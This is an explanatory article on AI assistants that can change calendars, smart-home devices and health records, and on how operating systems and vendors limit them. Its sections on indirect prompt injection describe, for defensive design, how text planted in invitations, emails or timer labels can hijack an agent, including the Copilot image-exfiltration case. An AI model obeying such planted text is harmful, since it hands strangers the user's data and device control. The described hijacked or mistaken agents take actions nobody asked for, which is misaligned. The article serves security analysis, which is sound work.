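# AI assistants that can change health data, smart homes and calendars

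## What a personal assistant can change, and how it goes wrong

A personal assistant, such as Apple's Siri, Google's Gemini or Amazon's Alexa+, is a program on a phone, watch or home speaker that carries out spoken or typed requests. Older assistants matched each request against a fixed list of commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song. Current ones use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what text comes next, so they can handle requests that no programmer foresaw. In June, Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt Siri, called Siri AI, which it planned to withhold at first from iPhones in the European Union and from all its devices in China. Apple released it on 14 September, according to the company's newsroom.

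A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it carry out tasks by calling functions in other programs. Some of those functions only read data, such as tomorrow's appointments. Others give the agent write access, meaning it can create, change or delete data, or operate a device. An assistant without write access can still give a bad answer, but one with write access can also cancel an appointment or turn off the heating in winter by mistake.

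### One request, step by step

A user might say, "What is on my calendar today, and turn the heating down." The phone turns the speech into text. The assistant's software then assembles a prompt, which is the full text that the model will receive. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's words, a list of available functions with a short description of each, and perhaps some context such as the time or the contents of the screen.

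The model cannot open the calendar itself, so it outputs a tool call, which is a request to run a particular function with particular values, such as "list events, today". Ordinary code runs the function and adds the result to the prompt. Google Cloud offers businesses a calendar connector with functions named "List events", "Search events" and "Respond to event", and it asks users for one permission to read events and another to create, update or delete them.

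The model now receives the longer prompt, which includes today's events, and outputs a second tool call, "set temperature, hallway, 18". The user gave no temperature, so the model had to choose one. Code sends the command to the thermostat, which reports its new setting, and this is also added to the prompt. The model then writes the reply, which lists two meetings and mentions that the heating is at 18 degrees.

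Developers call this cycle the agent loop. *Secure your app*, a June 2026 Apple talk for developers, describes the same sequence of model output, execution and returned result, repeated until the model can answer. In Siri AI, a component that Apple calls the system orchestrator connects the model to an index of the user's content and to a "toolbox" of actions that apps offer. According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini on Android can also operate an app through its screen, as a person would, if the user allows it for that app.

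In the example, the calendar entries enter the prompt before the model outputs the thermostat command, so text in those entries can affect the heating.

### What the products can read and write

The products differ most clearly in how they handle door locks. Google does not let the Gemini app unlock a door, so the app sends the user to Google Home to do it by hand. Siri can unlock a door, but the user must unlock the phone first, according to Apple's *Control your home with Siri*. Both assistants can change the heating.

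Google's and Apple's assistants are more alike in what they can do with calendars. According to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*, Gemini can create, reschedule and cancel events but cannot invite guests, which also removes one way to send information to a stranger. Apple advertises adding and editing events from a plain description. The MacRumors guide to the June test version of Siri AI gave "Move my 2pm meeting to Thursday" as a sample request.

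Access to health data varies more between assistants. Apple's *Turn Siri's access to your Health app data on or off* covers readings such as blood pressure and body temperature, and the Apple Watch user guide says users can also log medications and menstrual cycles through Siri on the watch. Google has a separate product, Google Health Coach, which lets users correct a log by chat, for example by shortening yesterday's run from 5.3 miles to 4.7. The coach can also read medical records that Google has synced from a healthcare provider. ChatGPT can read connected medical records too, but according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, it can edit only a profile inside ChatGPT. Write access can also extend to appointments. AI News reported in August 2026 that US users could book healthcare providers in the Gemini app through the booking service Zocdoc.

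**Read and write access of Siri, Gemini, Google Health Coach and ChatGPT's health feature, 2026 (without Alexa+)**

| Assistant and area | Reads | Writes | Limits | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI, calendar | Events | Adds, edits and moves events | Supported devices and languages only | Apple, November; MacRumors, June |
| Siri, home | Device status, such as whether the garage door is shut | Lights, heating, locks, security system | No unlocking of doors from a locked phone | Apple, just before iOS 27 |
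| Siri, health | Certain Health app data | Readings, medications, cycles | User can switch access off | Apple and Apple, before iOS 27 |
| Gemini, calendar | Events | Creates, renames, reschedules and cancels events | No inviting guests; no editing the location or description of an existing event | Google, March |
| Gemini, home | Device information, including shared devices | Lights, heating, blinds, appliances | No unlocking of doors; no action that needs a PIN | Google, April |
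| Google Health Coach | Activity, sleep, synced medical records | Creates and updates logs | Separate from the Gemini assistant | Google and Google, undated |
| ChatGPT, health | Apple Health data, connected US medical records | Its own lists of conditions, medications and family history | No changes to Apple Health or a provider's records | OpenAI, autumn |

These features change often. Apple's help material on home and health predates Siri AI, although Apple's *Home app* still advertised voice control of the home in November 2026. Google published Gemini's limits in the spring and may have loosened them since.

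### How text in an invitation becomes a command

Anyone can send a calendar invitation to someone whose address they know, so Apple tells developers to treat calendar entries as untrusted content. This means text, images or sound that the agent reads and that someone other than the user could have written. Emails, web pages and shared documents are also untrusted content. In an indirect prompt injection, an invitation's description might contain an instruction addressed to the assistant, which the model follows as if the user had given it. This can happen without the attacker touching the phone, and even if the user never opens the invitation.

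This works because of how language models process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack. Programs use the language SQL to query databases, and for years attackers could type SQL commands into a web form and have the database run them. Programmers can now reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from what the visitor typed so that the database can't run the visitor's text.

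A language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's invitation as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, and predicts the next one. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the invitation as untrusted or training the model to give the user's words priority. But David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

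The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, is especially sceptical of products that filter out malicious text. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that vendors often advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways and needs only one version to get through. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to say things its maker forbids. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the maker, whereas prompt injection harms the person whose calendar the assistant can change.

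An injection can change an action the user requested or trigger a different one. Apple calls the first data poisoning. For example, the user asks to message their mother, and the message goes to the attacker. In the heating example, the thermostat command would still run, but with the attacker's temperature. Apple calls the second action poisoning. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the model instead opens a web page the attacker chose, with the email's text added to the address. Data poisoning is probably harder for a user to spot, because the assistant still performs the kind of action they requested when they expect it.

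### Borrowed authority

The person who sent the invitation cannot control the thermostat, but the assistant can because the owner connected it. Security engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy, meaning a component that uses its high privileges on behalf of someone who has none. The thermostat receives a valid command from an authorised account, so nothing appears wrong.

Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy in conventional software by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably tell whose words it is acting on. It is therefore sensible for designers to assume that a successful injection lets the attacker directly use every function the agent can call. David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some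 party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

The rule is attractive, but taken literally it would block the harmless request in the heating example. Once the model has read a stranger's invitation, it would have only the stranger's rights, which do not include changing the thermostat. The software could avoid this by adjusting the heating before it reads the calendar, or by asking the user for approval.

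Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an agent is open to data theft. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Loading an image is enough to meet the third condition, because the image's web address can carry stolen text to the attacker's server. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security demonstrated such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. They planted instructions in a single email, and the assistant followed them later, when the recipient asked about something unrelated. The data left through an image that loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes the case and points out that the new Siri combines the same three elements.

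Willison observes that vendors usually respond to such reports by blocking the image or link that carried the data out. That is a reasonable defence against theft, but it does not stop an attacker who wants to turn off the heating or delete calendar events, because that attacker needs nothing sent back. Apple therefore widens the third element from external communication to any action with a side effect, including spending money, deleting photos and moving physical devices. One could go further, since an attack on the heating does not require private data either, only a hostile invitation and a working thermostat command.

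Even a seemingly harmless action like setting a timer can have a side effect that matters. Apple's presenters describe an action that sets a timer with an optional text label. The model fills in the label, so a prompt injection can put further instructions there. When the user later asks which timers are running, the label enters a new prompt and contaminates that conversation, even though the user has read nothing suspicious in it.

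### Mistakes and misuse without an attacker's text

An unintended action is one that the user did not ask for, or asked for with different details. An attacker can cause one by injecting instructions, but the model can also cause one by making a mistake. For example, "Turn the heating down" does not specify the room or the temperature, so the model may guess wrong. If the user knows two Annas, "Cancel my next meeting with Anna" may lead it to cancel the wrong meeting.

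Google warns that Gemini can hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and provides an undo button for calendar changes. But if Gemini moves a meeting, the guests may already have an email about the new time before the user undoes the change. For home devices, Google says Gemini's controls are "for convenience only" and that users should not rely on them where someone could be injured if a device fails to start or stop. That warning would seem to cover an electric heater in an elderly parent's bedroom, and heaters are on Google's list of devices that Gemini can control.

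People with legitimate access can also misuse an assistant. Several people often share a home system, and connecting Gemini gives it control of every home and device that the user's account can reach, including those that other people share with the account later. A former partner whose account still has access can turn off the heating by asking the assistant. Defences against prompt injection don't prevent this, because the instruction comes from the user, and a more accurate model would only carry it out more reliably.

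It can be hard to tell afterwards what caused a change. If a thermostat dropped to 12 degrees at three in the morning on a command from Anna's account, the cause could be a hostile invitation, a misheard sentence or Anna herself. Apple keeps a history for locks, garage doors, security systems and some thermostats in homes with a suitable hub. According to Apple's *Control accessories with Home on iPhone*, every member of the home except guests can view up to 30 days of this history and see, for example, who unlocked a door and when. The home's owner, or any member with permission to add and edit accessories, can turn the history off, which permanently deletes all earlier entries.

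## How phone operating systems limit what an agent may do

Apple and Google designed their phone operating systems to control apps, years before agents existed. Each app runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can use its own files but not those of other apps. When an app needs something outside its sandbox, such as the camera or the contacts, the system asks the user for permission. The user usually answers once for each kind of data, and the answer holds until they change it in the settings.

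Health data has the most detailed version of this model. iPhone apps reach the Health app's data through a framework called HealthKit, and they must request separate permission to read and to write each type of data. A user can therefore let a smart scale's app add body weights without letting it see their heart rate. HealthKit hides refusals from apps, because a refusal could hint at a diagnosis. If the user denies an app access to blood glucose readings, the app finds no readings from other sources, as if none existed. An app can delete only entries that it saved itself.

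Android's counterpart, Health Connect, also requires separate permissions to read and write each type of data, and lets an app change or delete only its own entries. By default, an app cannot read data from more than 30 days before the user first gave it permission.

Operating system permissions are deterministic safeguards, meaning that ordinary code enforces them whatever the model outputs. If an assistant's app has no permission to write to Apple Health, no hidden instruction in an email can make it write there. ChatGPT's health feature, for example, only reads from Apple Health, and according to OpenAI the user chooses which categories of data it can see.

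Permission for an app does not show that the user wanted a particular action. If a user lets an assistant record their weight, the permission covers the weight they dictated, the same weight with a misplaced decimal point, and a weight that a hostile email told the model to enter. In each case, a permitted app writes a permitted type of data. The rule that an app may delete only its own entries also protects less data as the user logs more through the assistant. If they log everything through it, the assistant can delete most of the record.

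The gap mattered less when a person pressed the button for each change or a programmer had decided in advance what the app would write. An agent's model picks the action and its details each time, often after reading text from strangers. The operating system therefore needs a second check when the agent acts, and Apple and Google have approached this differently.

### How Siri decides when to ask

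An App Intent is an action that an app makes available to Siri and other system features. Developers can define their own intents or adopt a schema, Apple's template for a common kind of action. Apple groups the schemas into domains. The calendar domain includes schemas for creating, updating and deleting an event, and Apple gives "Cancel the meeting" as an example of a request that the deletion schema should handle.

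A schema provides the model with information about what an action does and the operating system with information about what could go wrong. In its June security talk for developers, Apple explained that every schema carries risk metadata, an internal label based on the action's side effects. The schema for deleting photos, for example, has a label for destructive effects. Apple also considers sending data out and updating content shared with other people risky. Developers do not write these labels because an action receives them automatically when it adopts the schema.

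When Siri's model chooses an action, the system passes the action's label to a Risk Evaluation component before anything runs. This component combines the label with what Apple calls the dynamic state of the system into an overall risk. If the risk is high, Siri asks the user for confirmation, and if the user declines, the app never receives the command.

The strength of this design is that the check runs outside the model that chooses the action. An injected instruction might lead the model to try to delete photos, but it should not be able to make separate code skip the question. The strength of the guarantee depends on details Apple left out of the talk, including what the dynamic state contains and how the component weighs it. Apple advises developers to start with deterministic safeguards because they are easier to audit, but outsiders can't audit this check.

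A fixed list of dangerous actions would not be enough, because even a timer label can carry an attacker's instructions into a later conversation, as described earlier. The title of a calendar event or a note attached to a medication entry could do the same. Asking for confirmation before every timer would annoy users, but Apple considers it unsafe to skip confirmation entirely, so the system decides whether to ask based on its current state. Presumably a plain request for a three-minute timer runs at once, while the same action may need confirmation after Siri has read a stranger's text.

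A confirmation only helps if the user reads it, and it doesn't protect against someone other than the owner talking to Siri. Siri works from the lock screen, so anyone holding the phone can try a command. Developers who design their own App Intent choose whether the user must unlock the phone first. If they adopt a schema, Apple sets a default that they can only make stricter. If they try to weaken it, the app won't build, and the programming tools show the minimum that Apple allows. This protects users from careless developers but offers little protection from a hostile invitation, because the owner has normally unlocked the phone by the time Siri reads the invitation.

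Developers who build their own agent inside an app with Apple's Foundation Models framework have to add their own checks. The framework lets them run code before every tool call, and if that code reports an error, the tool does not run. Apple demonstrated this with an invented app that asks the user before it orders tea. In the sample code, the app asks only before using the one tool that the developer listed by name. If the developer later added a second tool that spends money and forgot to list it, that tool would run without confirmation.

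The same framework lets developers alter text before the model reads it. They can remove personal details so that the model cannot leak them, or put markers around a public feed to show the model that the text is untrusted. Apple calls the markers spotlighting and describes them as a probabilistic safeguard, meaning that they lower the chance of failure but an attacker can defeat them. Developers must reapply these changes each time the model runs unless they take an extra step to save them.

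### Opening Siri AI to every kind of app

Siri AI could act in other companies' apps from its release in September, according to Viticci's review *iOS and iPadOS 27* (2026). At first, this worked only in the kinds of app for which Apple had written suitable schemas. Apple's *App schema domains* lists the areas that work with Siri, including calendar, clock, camera and audio. ArcTouch, an app development agency, also names mail, messages, notes, photos and several others, but nothing for health or the home. Other Apple schemas, such as those for books and journaling, work only with its Shortcuts app, according to an answer in the developer forum thread *Shortcut-specific domains?*.

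Developers whose apps fit none of the domains could still use a more limited feature called App Shortcuts. It lets an app offer Siri up to ten actions, an Apple engineer explained in another forum thread, *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*. A pharmacy's app could presumably offer a refill request this way.

On 3 November, Apple announced that it would drop the restriction to its own domains. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) collects the announcement and developers' reactions. Under a preview in the test version of iOS 27.3, any app can offer Siri AI any action its developer has built. Apple's examples include booking a reservation and placing an order. Users will often not need to name the app. For example, if a ride-hailing app is showing a trip in progress, Siri should understand that "change the ride address" refers to that trip.

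The preview also introduces skills, which are text files that a developer puts in an app to guide Siri through a complicated request. *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) reports that Siri first loads only the names and descriptions of the available skills, then loads a skill's full text when it needs it. The text can specify which action Siri should use for each step and what it should avoid. Apple has written some skills itself, including one for editing text in the Notes app, and has begun to expand what Siri can do in Apple's own apps. One of Apple's examples is a request to archive every file the user has not opened in over a year, where a misunderstanding could affect hundreds of files.

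Ordinary users cannot yet use these custom actions in other companies' apps. Levytam (2026) reported in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* that developers can test them internally and that Apple will accept finished apps for its store in spring. Antipov (2026), in the Russian security news report *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать*, gives the date as spring 2027 and adds that Apple may still refine its rules for developers before then.

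Those rules will matter because the old restriction had a safety benefit. A schema lets Siri recognize that an action deletes something, and it sets a minimum requirement for unlocking the phone. A developer's custom action, such as "open the clinic's cancellation form", has no schema. Apple said in June that all App Intents receive risk metadata, but also that the metadata belongs to the schemas, and it did not explain how Siri would rate an action without one. Developers decide whether a custom action requires an unlocked phone. Many of the developers Tsai quotes are understandably delighted to escape Apple's domains, but for a lock or an insulin log, a cautious default from Apple would be worth having.

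Antipov reports that Apple warns in its release notes of a bug in the test version. Siri AI may sometimes show an app's data without asking the user to unlock the device, even where the developer has required it. Antipov found no evidence of real attacks, and Apple may well fix the bug before release.

### Functions and screen control on Android

Google's closest equivalent to the App Intent is the AppFunction, an action that an Android app makes available to authorised agents. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the developer marks certain functions in the app's code, and a software library generates a list of them, which Android indexes. An agent such as Gemini can search the index, pick a function and run it with values from the user's request. For "Add Mom's birthday party to my calendar for next Monday at 6 PM", the agent would call the calendar app's function for creating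 events, with a title and a start time.

On Android, the developer describes each function in ordinary language, whereas Apple's schemas use a fixed vocabulary. Android's approach gives developers more freedom but gives the operating system less information for judging how risky an action is. Google's overview mentions no equivalent of Apple's risk metadata and no confirmation by Android itself. The agent selects and executes the function, so the agent seems to be responsible for asking the user first.

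In one of Google's own examples, the user asks the agent to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent reads text that someone else wrote and then changes the user's data, the same sequence that an indirect prompt injection relies on. The worst likely result here is an incorrect shopping list, but the permission system would treat the request the same way if the function that changes the data belonged to a calendar or heating app.

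Android limits agents mainly by controlling which programs may act as one. A program needs a permission called EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS to find and run other apps' functions. Fahrezi's *Add AppFunctions related permissions* describes an early version of this permission, which Google intended for preinstalled apps that serve as the phone's assistant. In a later version, found in the copy of Android's source code kept by the e Foundation, which develops an Android variant without Google's apps, a program must also be on a list of approved agents on the device. According to Liao (2025), in *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*, an agent missing from the list cannot see the descriptions of functions that require the permission. Other parts of the code let an agent give up its access to a single app. Google's engineers put much of this behind switches that turn features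 on or off, so the code doesn't show which features are active on a given phone.

Most apps don't offer AppFunctions yet. For these, Google is developing UI automation, in which the agent taps and types on the app's screen. In *The Intelligent OS*, McCullough (2026) announced a first test in February on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and some Pixel 10 models. It covered selected apps for food delivery, groceries and ride-hailing in the United States and Korea. Users could follow the agent's progress in a live view and take over at any point.

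Screen control makes an agent's actions harder for the operating system to limit. An App Intent or AppFunction has a name and a list of values, so the system can at least identify a request to create an event for Monday. When an agent taps the screen, the system receives the tap's location, and a tap on "Delete" looks much like a tap on "Save". Code that reads the button's label would have to guess what the app will do next.

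Google compensates mainly by limiting which apps the agent can use and by keeping it visible. Gemini needs the user's permission for each app and, according to Google, starts automating a task only when the user tells it to. A notification that the user cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen while the agent works in the background. Google also says that Gemini "is designed to require user confirmation" before purchases. It does not specify whether separate code blocks the purchase or the model has only learned to stop and ask, and only the first would be a deterministic safeguard.

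The original choice of apps was also a sensible limit, because a wrong grocery order costs money but does not unlock a door or alter a medication list.

It is less clear how far Google has moved beyond these tests. McCullough wrote in February that Gemini could already use AppFunctions in calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers, and that Google wanted to reach more users and developers with Android 17. In May, Google's overview still described the Gemini integration as a private preview with trusted testers, open to a limited number of apps and agents. Both accounts could be true if Google first admitted a few partners. Google also promised a setting, due "later this year", for turning automation on in specific apps, and new defences against prompt injection. These documents describe Google's plans for Android 17 and do not confirm what it delivered.

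### Who may act as the agent

Apple reserves the deepest access for Siri, which has led to a dispute with the European Commission. In June, Apple (2026) warned that giving other assistants the same access would let them send messages, make purchases and act in any app, and that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and alter files. It proposed a component called Trusted System Agent, which would stand between other companies' assistants and the phone. Apple wanted to introduce it over 18 months while launching Siri AI in the European Union, but says the Commission refused. Apple has a commercial interest in limiting rivals' access, but the danger it describes is real and also applies to Siri AI.

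Developers without such access have long been able to use Android's accessibility service instead. Google created it for apps that help disabled people, such as screen readers, and it lets an app read what is on the screen and press buttons in other apps. The user has to switch it on in the settings and sees a warning. After that, the app can act almost anywhere, which is why criminals have used the service in malware that operates victims' banking apps. Google requires apps in its store to declare why they need it. An agent that uses the service doesn't need help from other apps' developers, but the user's single approval covers everything from reading a recipe to sending money.

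In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of an assistant called Doubao on the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE. The assistant could work through several apps on its own, for example to compare prices and prepare an order. It did this with INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission that lets software insert taps and keystrokes as if the user had made them. Android grants this permission only to software that the phone's manufacturer has digitally signed, so an app from a store cannot get it. ByteDance could use it because ZTE cooperated.

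Within days, users reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, was logging them out or warning of an abnormal login. Others ran into restrictions in shopping, payment and banking apps. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said that it had taken no special measures and that the assistant might have triggered existing security checks. ByteDance replied that the assistant used the permission only with the user's consent and handed back control for sensitive steps such as payments. ByteDance nevertheless removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. It then restricted the assistant's use in financial apps and some games, and for collecting rewards that apps offer to active users.

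A phone's owner can reasonably expect to delegate a tedious task to software of their choice, but app companies can also reasonably object. In a banking app, an artificial tap looks like the work of a fraudster who has taken over the phone, and the bank cannot tell whether the user agreed to it. App companies may also have commercial motives, since an agent that compares prices doesn't look at advertisements.

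The dispute could hardly have arisen with App Intents or AppFunctions, because the app's developer decides which actions to offer. A bank could offer a function for reading the balance but none for transfers. Developers lose that choice when an agent works through the screen, unless the app detects the agent and refuses it. Google's first test of UI automation avoided part of the problem by starting with selected apps.

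### Permission levels in ChatGPT and PINs for doors

ChatGPT runs as an app on other companies' systems, so OpenAI has added its own permission levels for connected services. The health feature has four: always ask, allow read actions, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions, which OpenAI marks as an elevated risk. Since September 2026, new health connections have followed the user's general setting for connected services, which allows low-risk actions unless the user has changed it.

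These levels are easier to understand than Apple's hidden risk evaluation, because users can see and choose them. They are also cruder, because users choose a level in advance for a whole class of actions. OpenAI's help page does not define which actions count as low-risk. OpenAI adds a case-by-case check for actions in other connected services that could reveal health data, such as sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health. Before ChatGPT takes such an action, further safeguards "help check" that the sharing matches the request, wording that suggests the safeguards are probabilistic. For some sensitive actions, ChatGPT may also ask the user.

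Companies use the word "confirmation" loosely, as changes to ChatGPT's own health profile show. A user can tell ChatGPT that they have stopped taking a drug and ask it to update their list of current medications. OpenAI says that ChatGPT shows a confirmation once it has saved the update, so the user is being notified of a change already made. If the model removed the wrong drug, a user who noticed could correct the list. The clinic's record would be unaffected, but ChatGPT would base later answers on the mistake.

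Door locks have had stricter checks since before language models arrived. Amazon's Alexa speakers can't unlock a door by voice until the user turns the feature on and chooses a PIN, which they must then say each time. Google's smart-home system lets a device's manufacturer require either a simple yes or a PIN before a command goes through. The manufacturer's service checks the PIN, so neither the assistant nor the speaker can bypass the check.

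A PIN is a good defence against prompt injection because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A hijacked model can output a command to unlock the door, but the door won't open without the PIN. However, a visitor can overhear the PIN, and if the system keeps spoken requests as text that the model can read later, an injected instruction might lead the model to find it there. Gemini avoids this by refusing any action that needs a PIN. Manufacturers mostly reserve PINs for locks, garage doors and alarms, so an agent can usually change a thermostat without one.

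### What the phone records afterwards

When a check fails, the user needs a record to find out what happened. Google has announced that Android's Privacy Dashboard, a settings page that lists which apps have used sensitive data, will soon show which AI assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. The Android code discussed above also contains a history of agents' access to AppFunctions. Software with a special management permission can clear this history, according to Liao in *Merge "Enable agent allowlist" into main*.

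A day is a short time in which to notice an unwanted change. Someone whose assistant moved a hospital appointment may not find out until they arrive at the clinic a week later. Google's description also mentions only which apps the assistant used. An entry recording that Gemini opened the calendar on Tuesday would not show whether it read the day's events or deleted one.

Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* describes a chronological list of past chats that Apple saves by default and copies to the user's other devices, with a setting to delete them automatically. The list can show what the user asked and what Siri replied, which helps to distinguish a misheard sentence from an action nobody requested. But if a hidden instruction changed a value while Siri was carrying out a request, Siri's reply may not mention it.

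Apple's servers would probably be of little help in investigating an accident. In *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a policy written before iOS 27, Apple says it may keep request data for up to two years to improve its products. It links the data to a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't connected to the user's Apple account. This protects privacy but makes it hard to piece together one person's requests. A more detailed log would make investigations and legal claims easier, but it would also be a running record of the user's health and movements.

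### Criticism of the controls

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has mainly criticised how much the assistants can read and how hard it is to find out. In *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, Klosowski (2026) accepts that the new Siri is more powerful and arguably more useful, but "at the cost of deeper access". Apple has merged Siri with the phone's search function, so even searching for a contact now invokes Siri. In a guide to protecting private chats on Android and iPhones, EFF complains of "poor documentation and weak guardrails". Its staff read the companies' documents but still could not establish the privacy practices as clearly as they wanted.

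Complaints about default settings predate Siri AI. At the time of iOS 18.3, heise online's *Siri learns from apps* reported that Apple had turned on the "Learn from this app" setting for every installed app once the user activated Siri or Apple Intelligence. Posts on social networks warned that this included banking and health apps. Scientific American wrote that the new version of Siri needs the mail, messages and calendars that Apple had spent years walling off.

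Google has addressed one of these worries, the complaint about documentation, by promising activity logs and saying that key parts of its AI security architecture are open source and that outside experts audit them. Weak guardrails are a separate problem, because a user can know exactly which apps an agent may enter and still have no protection against what it does there.

Some developers want Apple to go further on this point. In *Enhancement*, a post on Apple's developer forum, Ganapolsky asks for a check that would run before every App Intent. It would receive the action, its details and the identity of the agent calling it, then return one of four verdicts (allow, warn, deny or require confirmation) and leave a record on the device. An agent could read the calendar with little friction, but deletions would be denied or need confirmation, and payments would always need approval. Ganapolsky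 argues that the sandbox and one-time permissions do not cover an agent that takes many steps in a row, and that written guidance can't stop it midway. The argument holds up, although Ganapolsky has a stake in it and uses the post to advertise a product that does something similar for coding agents.

The thread contains no reply from Apple, but Apple has already built much of what is requested there. Siri's risk evaluation runs before each action and can stop it, and the Foundation Models framework gives developers a similar check for agents inside their own apps. Developers can require that the phone be unlocked, but they cannot otherwise see or influence Siri's decision about an action, and users have no record of that decision to read. With a check of the kind Ganapolsky proposes, the maker of an insulin-logging app could require Siri to confirm every dose, whatever the system's state.

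## Which actions could do the most harm: risk analysis

Designers need to know which actions could do enough harm to justify interrupting the user for confirmation. They can start by ranking actions by their worst outcome, but they also need to consider factors such as how soon the harm could occur and whether people would notice the change. A burglar can use an unlocked door within seconds, whereas deleting an allergy from a health record may cause harm only years later, when a doctor prescribes the wrong antibiotic. People who are awake at home will notice that the heating is off, but they probably won't notice a disabled alarm, because a working alarm is usually silent too.

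### Delay, detection and reversal

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) develops a vocabulary for such differences. The team, mostly Apple researchers, held workshops with 12 specialists in language models, AI safety and phone interfaces. The researchers began with three grades of reversibility: instant, possible in several steps, and impossible without outside help. The participants found this too simple. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message for only two minutes, and an order is easier to cancel before it ships than after. Undoing an action can also leave traces, such as a confirmation email someone has already received.

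The final list also covers delayed effects and whether the user can check that an action worked. For example, a garden watering system might keep running after its owner has turned it off by phone, and the owner may find out only from the water bill.

The researchers then had trained annotators label recordings of phone actions. The first two annotators agreed on an action's overall impact 95% of the time, but on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time. A designer who lets an assistant skip confirmation for "reversible" actions is relying on a label that trained people often disagree about.

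**Possible harm from a wrong action, by domain (reasoned estimates for a private household, assuming the action succeeds)**

| Action | How bad | How quickly it takes effect | How likely someone is to notice | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: medication entry changed | Life-threatening for some drugs, such as insulin | At the next dose | Low, unless the user checks the label or prescription | Entry: easily. A dose already taken: not at all |
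| Health: allergy entry deleted | Potentially fatal if someone prescribes from the list | Months or years later, or never | Very low | Easily, if someone remembers the allergy; copies may stay wrong |
| Home: door unlocked | Theft or assault if an intruder is nearby, otherwise nothing | Seconds | High if the lock sends an alert, low if everyone is asleep | Door: at once. A burglary: not at all |
| Home: heating off in winter | Discomfort for most people, dangerous for frail people and babies | Hours to days, depending on the building | High if a healthy adult is home, low if the house is empty | Heating: at once. Illness or burst pipes: slowly or not at all |
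| Home: alarm disabled | No direct harm, but no warning of a break-in or fire | When the emergency happens | Low | At once, if someone notices in time |
| Calendar: treatment appointment cancelled | From inconvenience to danger to life | On the day of treatment | High for a regular session, lower for a single scan months away | Easily at first, later only if the clinic has a free slot |
| Calendar: lunch with a friend deleted | Inconvenience | On the day | Fairly high, since the friend will call | Easily |

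A case like the one in the allergy row has already occurred, although no assistant was involved. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* (Bakor and Ramírez, 2026) describes a patient who went into anaphylactic shock after receiving amoxicillin at a Madrid hospital. The patient's allergy was missing from the electronic record, so the software gave no warning. Of the 223 patients in the study, only 88 had medication allergies recorded in both the hospital and primary-care systems. The two systems do not synchronise automatically, so a correction in one may never reach the other.

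The assistants described earlier cannot write to a clinic's records. A wrong entry in a phone or chatbot profile is less dangerous than one in those records, at least until a doctor, paramedic or chatbot relies on it.

Patients can catch errors in their medical records if they check them. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed 22,889 US patients who had read their visit notes. About 21% reported finding a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. One patient found an infusion dose that was wrong by a factor of ten. Patients who had read at least four notes were about three times as likely to report a serious mistake as those who had read one. The answers reflect what patients believed to be wrong, but they suggest that an altered entry can easily go unnoticed if the patient rarely opens the record.

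The danger of a wrong heating command depends on the building and the people in it. WHO (2018) gives 18 °C as a safe indoor temperature for the general population in cold seasons. How long a home stays warm after the heating stops depends on its insulation, airtightness and windows, and RMI's *Hours of Safety in Cold Weather* (2020) notes that this time varies widely between homes. Two people in Louisiana died indoors after a winter storm cut off power across the region, according to state officials cited by ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organisation. A power cut is worse than a wrong thermostat command because residents can't turn the heating back on. A wrong command is most dangerous for someone who can't correct it, such as a person with dementia who lives alone.

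### Scoring an attack

Carmakers needed a systematic way to compare such dangers once cars were connected to the internet. The standards bodies ISO and SAE began work on a car-security standard in 2016 and released it as ISO/SAE 21434 in August 2021. It sets out the main steps of a threat analysis and risk assessment without prescribing particular use cases (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023, *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*).

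In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) adapted the standard to assistants that run on Google's Gemini. They analysed 14 threats that rely on indirect prompt injection through a calendar invitation, email or shared file, and demonstrated most of them on their own accounts. They rated each threat's impact and likelihood, then used a matrix to combine the two ratings into a level of risk.

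Impact has five grades: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. The researchers grade each threat in four areas and keep only the worst grade:

- **Financial:** a loss below $100 is minor, and one above $10,000 is critical.
- **Operational:** the grade depends on how hard the action is to reverse. Rescheduling a deleted meeting is minor, and losing control of an account is critical.
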